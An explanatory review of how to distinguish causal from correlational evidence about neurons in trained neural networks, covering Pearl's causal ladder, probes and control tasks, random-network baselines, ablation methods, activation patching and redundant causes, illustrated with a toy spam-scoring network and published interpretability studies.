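# Causal and Correlational Evidence About Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks

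## What makes a claim about a neuron causal?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. To learn how a network works, researchers study single neurons by recording which inputs they respond to, switching them off, or examining how they developed during training. Correlational evidence shows that a neuron's activity goes together with something the network does, while causal evidence shows that the network would have behaved differently if the neuron had been different. Researchers often make causal claims when they have only correlational evidence.

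*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying networks, uses "neuron" to mean one dimension of a layer's output. A neuron's activation is the single number it outputs on a given input. In convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, "neuron" usually means a channel, which outputs a map with one number per image position.

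### A network with three neurons

Take a network that scores email messages for spam. It has two inputs: x1 is 1 if the message contains a link and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 if the message contains the word "free". Between input and output lies a hidden layer of three neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. After training, the activations are:

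- a1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- a2 = max(0, x1)
- a3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output layer takes these three numbers as its input and computes the score y = 1·a1 + 0·a2 + 2·a3.

| Message contains | a1 | a2 | a3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a link | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "free" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The weights started as random numbers and reached these values by gradient descent. For each training message, the procedure computes a loss of ½(y − t)², where y is the score and t is the desired score, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For v_j, the weight between neuron j and the output, the step is v_j ← v_j − η(y − t)a_j, where η sets the step size. A number called the seed determines the random choices of the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the messages. A checkpoint is a copy of the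 network saved at one moment in training.

### Three claims and their estimands

Suppose an engineer reports that neuron 2 "matters for the spam score". This claim could mean at least three things, and each meaning has its own estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure.

The engineer may mean only that the neuron's activity predicts the score. The estimand is then E[Y | a], the average score over the inputs on which the neuron happens to take the value a. If the four kinds of message are equally common, the average is 2.5 when neuron 2 is active and 0.5 when it is inactive. Someone who could see only this neuron would guess the score fairly well.

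Or the engineer may mean that changing the neuron in the trained network changes the score. That estimand is E[Y | do(a)]. The computer scientist Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses "do" to mark an intervention, which means setting a value from outside. Here the experimenter fixes the activation at a for every message and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Neuron 2 has zero weight to the output, so the average score is 1.5 whether the experimenter sets the neuron to 0 or to 1. The two-point gap in the observed averages comes entirely from a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities correlate though neither affects the other. The confounder here is the link, which activates neuron 2 and also raises the score through neurons 1 and 3.

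Confounding can also inflate a real effect. The score is 4 when neuron 3 is active and averages about 0.67 when it is silent, a gap of about 3.33. Setting neuron 3 to 1 on every message gives an average score of 3, and setting it to 0 gives 1, so the true effect is 2. The other 1.33 arises because neuron 1 is also at its highest whenever neuron 3 is active.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use a definition from the philosophy of science under which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else stays fixed. By that standard, almost any neuron with a non-zero weight to the output is a cause of the output. A useful causal claim must also specify how much the output changes, on which inputs, and for which setting of the neuron.

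The remaining reading is that the neuron, or a property of it such as its starting weights, affected the outcome of training. Studying the finished network cannot establish this. In the update rule above, the error (y − t) depends on all three neurons. If neuron 2 began with a large weight to the output and already raised the score of messages with links, this changed the error on those messages and therefore the updates to the weights of neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 2 could have affected what both other neurons learned and still ended with a weight of zero. Conversely, a neuron may be important in the finished network even though another neuron would have learned the same function, and the final accuracy would have been the same, if the network had been trained without it.

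The estimand for this training claim is the average, over seeds, of Y(altered run) − Y(unaltered run). Here Y is a measurement on a finished network, such as its error rate on new messages. The alteration must be a definite change, such as starting neuron 2 with a weight of zero to the output. The estimands for prediction and for intervention in a trained network average over inputs, but this one averages over training runs, so testing one network on a million messages still provides evidence from only one run.

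Claims about training can also be confounded, though the risk is lower for starting weights that the program draws independently at random. A correlation across many runs between one of these weights and the outcome has no common cause, because the weight was assigned randomly, like a treatment in a clinical trial. A property measured at a later checkpoint can still be confounded, since earlier events in the run may have influenced both the property and the outcome.

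### Pearl's hierarchy

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. Association, P(y | x), concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns the effect of an action, such as whether taking aspirin will relieve a headache. A counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Asking whether aspirin was what stopped a headache is a counterfactual question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) contrasts interventional questions, which typically concern future outcomes, with counterfactual ones, which typically concern past events.

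Information from a higher rung can answer questions on a lower one, but not the reverse. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what doubling a price would do. Old sales records can't answer this, even if the price was once that high, because market conditions may have been different then. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one rung do not determine the answers on higher rungs. A structural causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors.

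If we assume that a single measured variable Z is the only confounder of X and Y, we can calculate the effect of an intervention from observation alone with Pearl's adjustment formula: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z)P(z). That is, we compare cases that share the same Z, then average over Z. The spam network shows why this rarely helps with neurons. If Z is whether a message has a link, the formula requires the scores of messages that activate neuron 2 but have no link, and there are none. In an ordinary trained network, each input determines every activation, so we can see the same input with two different values of one neuron only by setting the value ourselves.

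Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has a system's mechanisms can answer any causal question about it by computation or simulation. They had sciences such as Newtonian physics in mind, but a trained network also fits this description well. Mueller and colleagues accordingly treat the network's computation graph, the full list of which number feeds into which, as a causal graph. For a given input, they measure a neuron's effect as the difference in some output measure between a normal run and a run with the neuron set to another value.

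Of the engineer's three readings, the prediction claim belongs on Pearl's associational rung, and the claim about changing the trained network belongs on the interventional rung. The training claim, averaged over seeds, is also interventional, with the change made to the training run. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so one could estimate it from altered and unaltered runs that share no seeds. Only the question of whether a particular run would have produced a different network is counterfactual, and answering it requires a rerun with the same seed.

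### The ladder applied to networks

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (February 2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues asked researchers to place every claim about a network's internals on Pearl's ladder and to match it with evidence from the same rung. Their running example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. The example concerns the activations of a whole layer, but the same logic applies to single neurons.

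If some activations in a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the behaviour. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. That result does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. To make a claim on the counterfactual rung, the researcher would take one prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request and say which change to the activations would have made it refuse.

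Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often authors claim more than their methods support. They compared the rung of each paper's method with the rung implied by its wording, counting "correlates with" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "stores" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording implied a higher rung than the method's. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because the paper described an intervention as if it had uncovered the unique mechanism. In 12.4% of scored claims, the wording was two rungs too high.

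These figures are a somewhat rough measure of language. A language model made the primary annotations, and agreement among the seven models that repeated the work was moderate (0.56 for the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement). Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. When Joshi and colleagues excused the cases that rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47%. They warn against reading the result as a sign that the underlying findings are wrong, which seems right, since a paper can use too strong a verb for a sound experiment. Still, the result means that the verb in an abstract is a poor guide to what the experimenters did.

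Their most debatable claim is that counterfactuals are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". One counterfactual question is what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the background factors behind the actual run, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction computes the new outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that copying activations from one prompt to another performs only the action step, because nobody has specified a structural model that defines what stays fixed.

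This looks too strict for claims about raw activations, which can be checked directly. The background factors of a single run are the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used to pick the next word. An experimenter can hold all of them fixed, swap in the new activations and see what the model would have written. The objection does apply when the claim is about a concept, for example that the model would have answered "Rome" had it *represented the location* differently. Layer 5 may carry much other information about the Eiffel Tower, and the swap replaces all of it. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether a network treats sentiment and topic separately without examples in which one changes and the other does not. An ordinary swap lacks this control, so showing that a neuron's *meaning* changed an output takes much more evidence than showing that its value did.

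### What full access does and does not settle

Causal claims about neurons are much harder to test in brains than in artificial networks. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, list several advantages of studying an artificial network. Researchers can record every unit at once in response to any stimulus, they have the complete set of connection weights, and they can silence or perturb units precisely. They also know every stimulus the network has received and the learning procedure that produced its weights. Pearl remarks that nobody can take patients who received a drug and see how they would have fared without it, but researchers can make the equivalent comparison in a network if they have its seed and software that repeats its computations exactly.

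Yet Barrett and colleagues observed that this access had not produced an understanding of how the networks work, and they took this as a warning to neuroscience that better instruments are necessary but not sufficient. Millière and Buckner attribute part of the problem to the difference between a description and an explanation. Writing out a language model as a mathematical function, correct in every detail, would not explain why the model behaved as it did in a particular case.

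With a network's weights, an experimenter can compute the effect of setting any one neuron to zero, but can't test every combination of neurons in a large layer. A layer of n neurons has 2^n subsets that could be switched off together, and for 300 neurons that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testing neurons one at a time doesn't solve this, because the effect of switching one off can depend on whether another can compensate. The final weights also come from a single training run, so they don't show what network would have emerged from a different starting point.

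Access to a network therefore makes causal tests easy to run, but researchers still have to decide which ones to run. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers too often assume, without checking, that some property of a single neuron matters to the network's behaviour. They recommend stating a specific hypothesis and the result that would refute it. The engineer's remark about neuron 2, for example, could become the hypothesis that forcing the neuron from 0 to 1 raises the average spam score. Testing this takes eight runs of the network, and the average score stays at 1.5, which refutes the hypothesis.

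## Why can a neuron predict a behaviour without producing it?

Neuron 2 in the spam network predicts the score without affecting it, and its output weight shows why. The reason is much harder to find in a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, most of which affect the output through many later layers. A misleading correlation can come from the input, from the researcher's tools or dataset, or from chance, and each source needs its own control.

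### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a network reads customer messages, and z measures how angry a message is, with mean 0 and variance 1. Neurons A and B both copy z, each with a small disturbance from other words in the message. Only B has a non-zero weight to the output. Leaving out the cut-off at zero:

- A = z + e_A
- B = z + e_B
- y = 0·A + 3·B

If the disturbances are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between A and y is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Someone who records only A can account for 98% of the variance in y. But setting A to −5 or 5 does not change y, while raising B by 1 raises y by 3.

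The confounder is z. A researcher who could measure it would find that, among messages with the same z, B still correlates with y and A does not. Without the disturbances, A and B would be equal on every message, and no amount of observation could show which one the output depends on.

A search for "the anger neuron" may also choose arbitrarily between A and B, since both match z equally well. Researchers often search with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from activations. If training pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so that only a few neurons remain, the probe may keep A and drop B because of chance variation in the sample. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that choosing from a cluster of correlated neurons in this way can give a set that predicts well but is not unique.

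*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) gives each unit a correlational score and a causal score. Its units are the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, rather than hidden-layer neurons. The correlational score is information gain, IG = H(Y) − Σ_b P(b)H(Y | b), which measures how much the uncertainty H about a label Y falls once we know which of eight bins b the activation is in. The causal score is how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops under ablation, which removes the unit's contribution, here by setting it to zero. If the label is whether y is positive, neuron A has an information gain of about 0.8 bits out of a possible 1 and an ablation score of exactly 0.

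### Signals that later layers do not use

Trained networks can carry information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs with main verbs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense using each network's representation of a sentence, which consists of many activations rather than a single neuron's. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% of the time after training on ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

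Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors (lists of numbers representing words) that the networks started with. With random word vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a probe could even detect a letter that Ravichander and colleagues had inserted at random into half of the strings. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this irrelevant information, presumably because they had less room for it. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available to later layers, but not whether they use it.

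### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe's accuracy depends partly on what it can work out or memorize from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. These random tags played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe should succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

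| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons did nearly as well on random tags. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with a large gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on random tags. They call this gap selectivity, but it describes the probe, not any neuron. The gap also changes how the layers compare. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was wider on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognize there.

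Other researchers accepted the need for controls but criticized this control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the best possible model for the control task memorizes one tag per word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The representation may make random tags easier to learn. A small gap between accuracy on real and random tags is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but its size does not measure how much the network encodes.

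Some researchers use the difference between the average activations of two classes instead of training a classifier. Memorization is less of a concern with this method, but *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) still compares such differences with two baselines, shuffled labels and random directions.

Ranking single neurons by probe adds another difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examines it in a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 numbers that represent a word at a given layer. Antverg and Belinkov used three methods to rank them by relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender. The first used the weights of a linear probe, and the second used a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third and simplest used no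 probe and compared each neuron's average activation across the values of the property.

Researchers had usually judged a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top-ranked ones and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov found cases in which one probe using a random or deliberately reversed ranking was more accurate than another probe using its own best ranking, so accuracy depended on the probe at least as much as on the neurons.

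Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards their average for a different value of the property, and counted how often the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the simple ranking changed the form of 37% of words. The linear probe's ranking reached 29% with 50 neurons, and the bell-curve probe's ranking reached 25% with 80. The simple ranking did best in most of these interventions, although it had usually come last when judged by probe accuracy. But all three rankings did better than random ones, so the correlations helped to narrow the search.

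### Labels that hold on one dataset

People often name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for dimensions of the vector that represents a sentence in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets could have confidently labelled the neuron.

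Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without being told how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 dimensions with random weights), and 14% of randomly drawn sets. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has one meaning, or that it is more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

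Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences on similar topics lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other, and they share a topic only for that reason.

Some associations did hold more widely. The team tested whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Depending on the dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce across all four. But fewer than one in ten of the associations found in any one dataset held in all of them.

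A more recent approach specifies the inputs in advance. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studied hidden-layer neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. To find neurons for Python's `for` loop, he generated prompts with loops and control prompts with the word "for" in comments, strings and names, then compared each neuron's average activation on the two sets. Variable names, indentation and other surrounding features appeared at the rates found in public code. Changing those rates changed the measurements more than twice as much as drawing new prompts did, so the results still depended on the chosen population of inputs. The two sets also did not fully match in the other statements they contained.

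Even so, for 14 of 16 programming constructs, zeroing the 5% of neurons with the strongest readings harmed the final model's predictions more than zeroing random sets of the same size did. Each set contained 7,373 neurons, so the result does not show that any single neuron matters.

### The best of half a million neurons

A language model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons has 458,752 neurons. Suppose a researcher tests each one for a correlation with some behaviour and accepts those with p below 0.001. If no neuron is related to the behaviour, about 459 will still pass on average. The average is the same if the neurons are correlated with one another, but the false positives then tend to come in groups, which can look like a coherent mechanism.

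Chance correlations can also be large. If the neurons vary independently, the strongest of the 458,752 correlations will typically be about 0.45 with 100 prompts and about 0.15 with 1,000. The researcher picked the neuron for its high correlation, so that correlation is inflated, and only new prompts can give a fair estimate.

Statisticians have standard ways to limit false hits. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, the researcher would need p below about 0.0000001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false hits among all hits, which suits a search for candidates to test further. Retesting the hits on fresh prompts also works well, since on average fewer than one of 459 chance hits would pass the same threshold again.

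These remedies address chance correlations but not confounding. Neuron A's correlation of 0.99 would remain after any of them and reappear in every new sample of messages.

### What does a random network rule out?

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Without correcting for multiple tests, they found spots that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. With 300 sentences from film reviews and no correction, activity in several layers correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. The tests used principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, rather than single neurons. A correction would remove those weak correlations, but a probe on the same random network also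 predicted sentiment better than chance.

The probe succeeds because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe can learn that a review containing "terrible" is probably negative. Comparing a trained network with random guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in the text.

A fairer test compares the trained network with many random ones. The researcher gives B networks of the same design new random weights, runs the whole analysis on each, and calculates p = (1 + k)/(B + 1), where k is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks:

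- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better.
- For the locations of places, the test used another language model, Pythia-160m, and kept its trained word vectors while randomizing the later layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers were clearly better than that.

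Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers.

If a neuron scores higher than neurons in random networks, the design of the network, the input and the method of analysis did not produce the score by themselves. This does not show that the network uses the signal. If training taught neuron A to copy z, A would outscore neurons in any number of random networks and still have no effect on the output. A trained network may also depend on a signal that does not beat this baseline. For example, information about parts of speech is present in the word vectors and survives random layers, so random networks can score well on it even if the trained network uses it.

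The explanations a baseline rules out also depend on what the researcher randomizes. Wilam trained probes to distinguish Python constructs from the same words in other roles. The probes scored 50% with shuffled labels, 80% on the hidden neurons of an untrained network, and close to 100% on trained networks. Shuffling the labels tested only whether a probe could score well by luck, and by that comparison even the untrained network would have looked impressive. The untrained network showed how much of the score was possible without training the network. Probes with similar accuracy can also differ on another control. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But the first probe did only 20.6 points better on parts of speech than on the control task, against 31.4 for ELMo,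 so it probably relied more on recognizing words.

A comparison with B random networks cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 networks. A researcher testing 458,752 neurons individually would therefore need more than nine million random networks to pass a Bonferroni correction. It is more sensible to compare one number per network, such as the strongest correlation found anywhere in it.

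### Readable patterns in latent reasoning models

A random network is very different from a trained one, so a stricter control is a trained network that lacks only the proposed mechanism. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) used such controls on latent reasoning models, which are language models that carry out intermediate steps in internal states, called latent thoughts, instead of writing them down. These states are whole vectors of activations, not neurons, but the same question arises about whether a readable pattern contributes to the model's behaviour.

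Coconut is a model that feeds each latent thought back in as the next input. On a task that requires following links through a graph, earlier researchers could read several candidate paths from these thoughts, and the correct path became more probable at each step. They took this as a sign that the model was searching the graph. Aswal and colleagues trained a control with the same sequence of lessons but replaced the fed-back thoughts with fixed, learned symbols, and it showed the same pattern. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the order of the lessons, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore did not require feedback and seems to depend on the order of the lessons. They found a similar problem with CODI, a model whose latent thoughts seem to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic. Correct intermediate results were even more common in the control without feedback.

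They then removed the thoughts and measured how often each model still answered correctly:

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed lessons | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's apparent search was easy to read on the graph task, although the model hardly depended on its thoughts there. It depended on them heavily for arithmetic, except with the disturbed lessons, where removing them improved its performance. How readable a pattern is, then, is a poor guide to how much the model depends on the states that contain it.

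The models were small, with most results from GPT-2 small, and each learned only one task. Unchanged accuracy after the thoughts were removed also doesn't prove that they had no influence when present. When Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the directions in Coconut's thoughts to which its errors were most sensitive, its answers on the graph task changed more often than after equal changes in random directions. The model could evidently solve the task another way without the thoughts.

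## What does changing a neuron in a trained network show?

Aswal and colleagues tested latent thoughts by removing them from a trained model. An experimenter can test a single neuron in a similar way, by overwriting its activation while leaving the weights unchanged and comparing the output with that of a normal run. The methods differ mainly in the value they write in, which determines what conclusions the result can support.

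### Ways to overwrite an activation

Neuron 3 in the spam network shows how causal and correlational evidence differ. It outputs 1 only when a message contains both a link and the word "free". The network's score is a1 + 2·a3, where a1 and a3 are the outputs of neurons 1 and 3.

| Method | Message | Value written to neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | both | 0 | 4 → 2 |
| Mean ablation | both | 0.25, its average over the four kinds of message | 4 → 2.5 |
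| Resample ablation | both | 0, its value on another kind of message picked at random | 4 → 2 |
| Scaling by 2 | both | 2 | 4 → 6 |
| Patching to break | both | 0, copied from the link-only message | 4 → 2 |
| Patching to restore | link only | 1, copied from the message with both | 1 → 3 |

Ablation tests necessity, or whether the behaviour fails without the neuron's contribution. Zero ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the neuron's output differing from zero, while mean and resample ablation test whether it depends on the neuron's response to the particular input. Scaling shows how strongly the output responds to the neuron, which is useful for steering a model, but it is not evidence that the neuron is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. A neuron can have a large effect at twice its usual activation and a small one at its usual activation.

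Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. In "noising", the experimenter copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. In "denoising", the experimenter copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the behaviour returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it.

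For neuron 3, patching in either direction moves the score by two of the three points that separate the messages, because the output layer adds its inputs. The two directions can give different results when later layers combine neurons in other ways. If neuron C is active only when A and B both are, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either one is enough to activate C, restoring one restores the behaviour, but corrupting only one does nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss A and B in one of these two circuits.

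A neuron counts as "sufficient" here if restoring its activation alone brings back the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The head and both words are necessary for the answer, but the neuron passes the test without them because its copied activation already contains the results of all the earlier steps. The test therefore shows that the later layers can produce the answer from this activation, not that the neuron can produce it alone.

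The choice of prompts also limits what the experiment can show. To learn how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher could copy activations from "The Louvre is in", which finds components that handle the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the sentence instead finds components that handle the language. Neither test detects components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as any that represent the answer as a place.

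According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a mechanism is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

### A neuron that always outputs 5

Suppose neuron c outputs 5 on every input. A later neuron computes max(0, x + c − 5), where x is a useful signal between 0 and 1, so it normally outputs x. Setting c to zero changes the later neuron's output to max(0, x − 5), which is 0 for every input, so the signal disappears. Setting c to its mean, or to its value on another input, changes nothing, because both are 5.

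These results are consistent. The later neuron depends on receiving 5 from c, but c's output carries no information about the input. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the zero ablation that c detects something.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero, and measured the margin, the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and wrong letters. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions changed the margin by at most about 1%. Their activations typically had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions.

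The group had passed other common checks too. The individual effects of its 12 neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the whole group, and zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%. A comparison with random neurons shows that a group matters more than most, but not that it carries information about the question. Resampling from other questions is a better test of whether it does.

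The problem is general because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Zeroing an irrelevant component can also disturb relevant ones in later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to maintain good performance, because zero ablation was more disruptive.

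Mean activations can also be unrealistic. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the circle's centre, which no input produces. Resampling both neurons from the same input avoids this. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this kind of concern as a reason to copy real activations instead of using zeros or means.

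*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes replacing the activation instead with the constant that harms the model's performance least. For neuron c, that constant is 5. No other constant would reduce the remaining harm.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared replacement values in searches for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. The circuits consisted mostly of connections between components larger than single neurons. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to choose the right name, one search method gave a circuit with an error of 0.03 when it used activations from paired prompts, 0.28 with means and 0.29 with optimal constants. On the same task with Qwen-2.5, the errors were much closer, at 0.16, 0.19 and 0.15. The benchmark also judged every circuit by replacing activations in the rest of the network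 with those from paired prompts, which favours circuits found in the same way, so these results do not establish one replacement as best for every purpose. But for a claim about what information a neuron passes to the rest of the network, a real activation from a well-matched input is usually the most informative choice.

### Causes that hide each other

Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. The output is then 1. Setting either activation to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Someone who ablates only one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters.

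This is the first problem that Mueller raises for causal methods in interpretability. Most of these methods rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which the effect would not have happened without the cause. Philosophers have long known that this idea fails when two causes are each enough to produce the effect. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock is enough to shatter it, the bottle would still have broken had only one child thrown. Neither rock then counts as a cause under the counterfactual idea, though it would be odd to say that neither broke the bottle.

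Redundancy is common in trained networks, so Mueller expects searches based on ablation to miss many causes. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers using ablation will tend to overlook the more redundant kinds.

Large networks have too many combinations of neurons to test them all, so Mueller recommends also raising a component's activation on inputs where it is inactive. If a and b both start at 0, setting either to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so this test finds both neurons. It corresponds to patching in the restoring direction.

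Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown this exact kind of redundancy in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any of them makes a measurable difference. Researchers had, however, found backup components that take over when others fail. When they ablated an attention head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name into the answer, another head began copying it instead. Mueller compared this to a second rock that would have hit the bottle if the first had missed. Ablation reveals the main component, but it reveals the backup only after the main one has been removed.

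Such compensation also makes the main component look less important. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in one study, later compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 10 points to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 3, because the drop equals the component's contribution minus the compensation.

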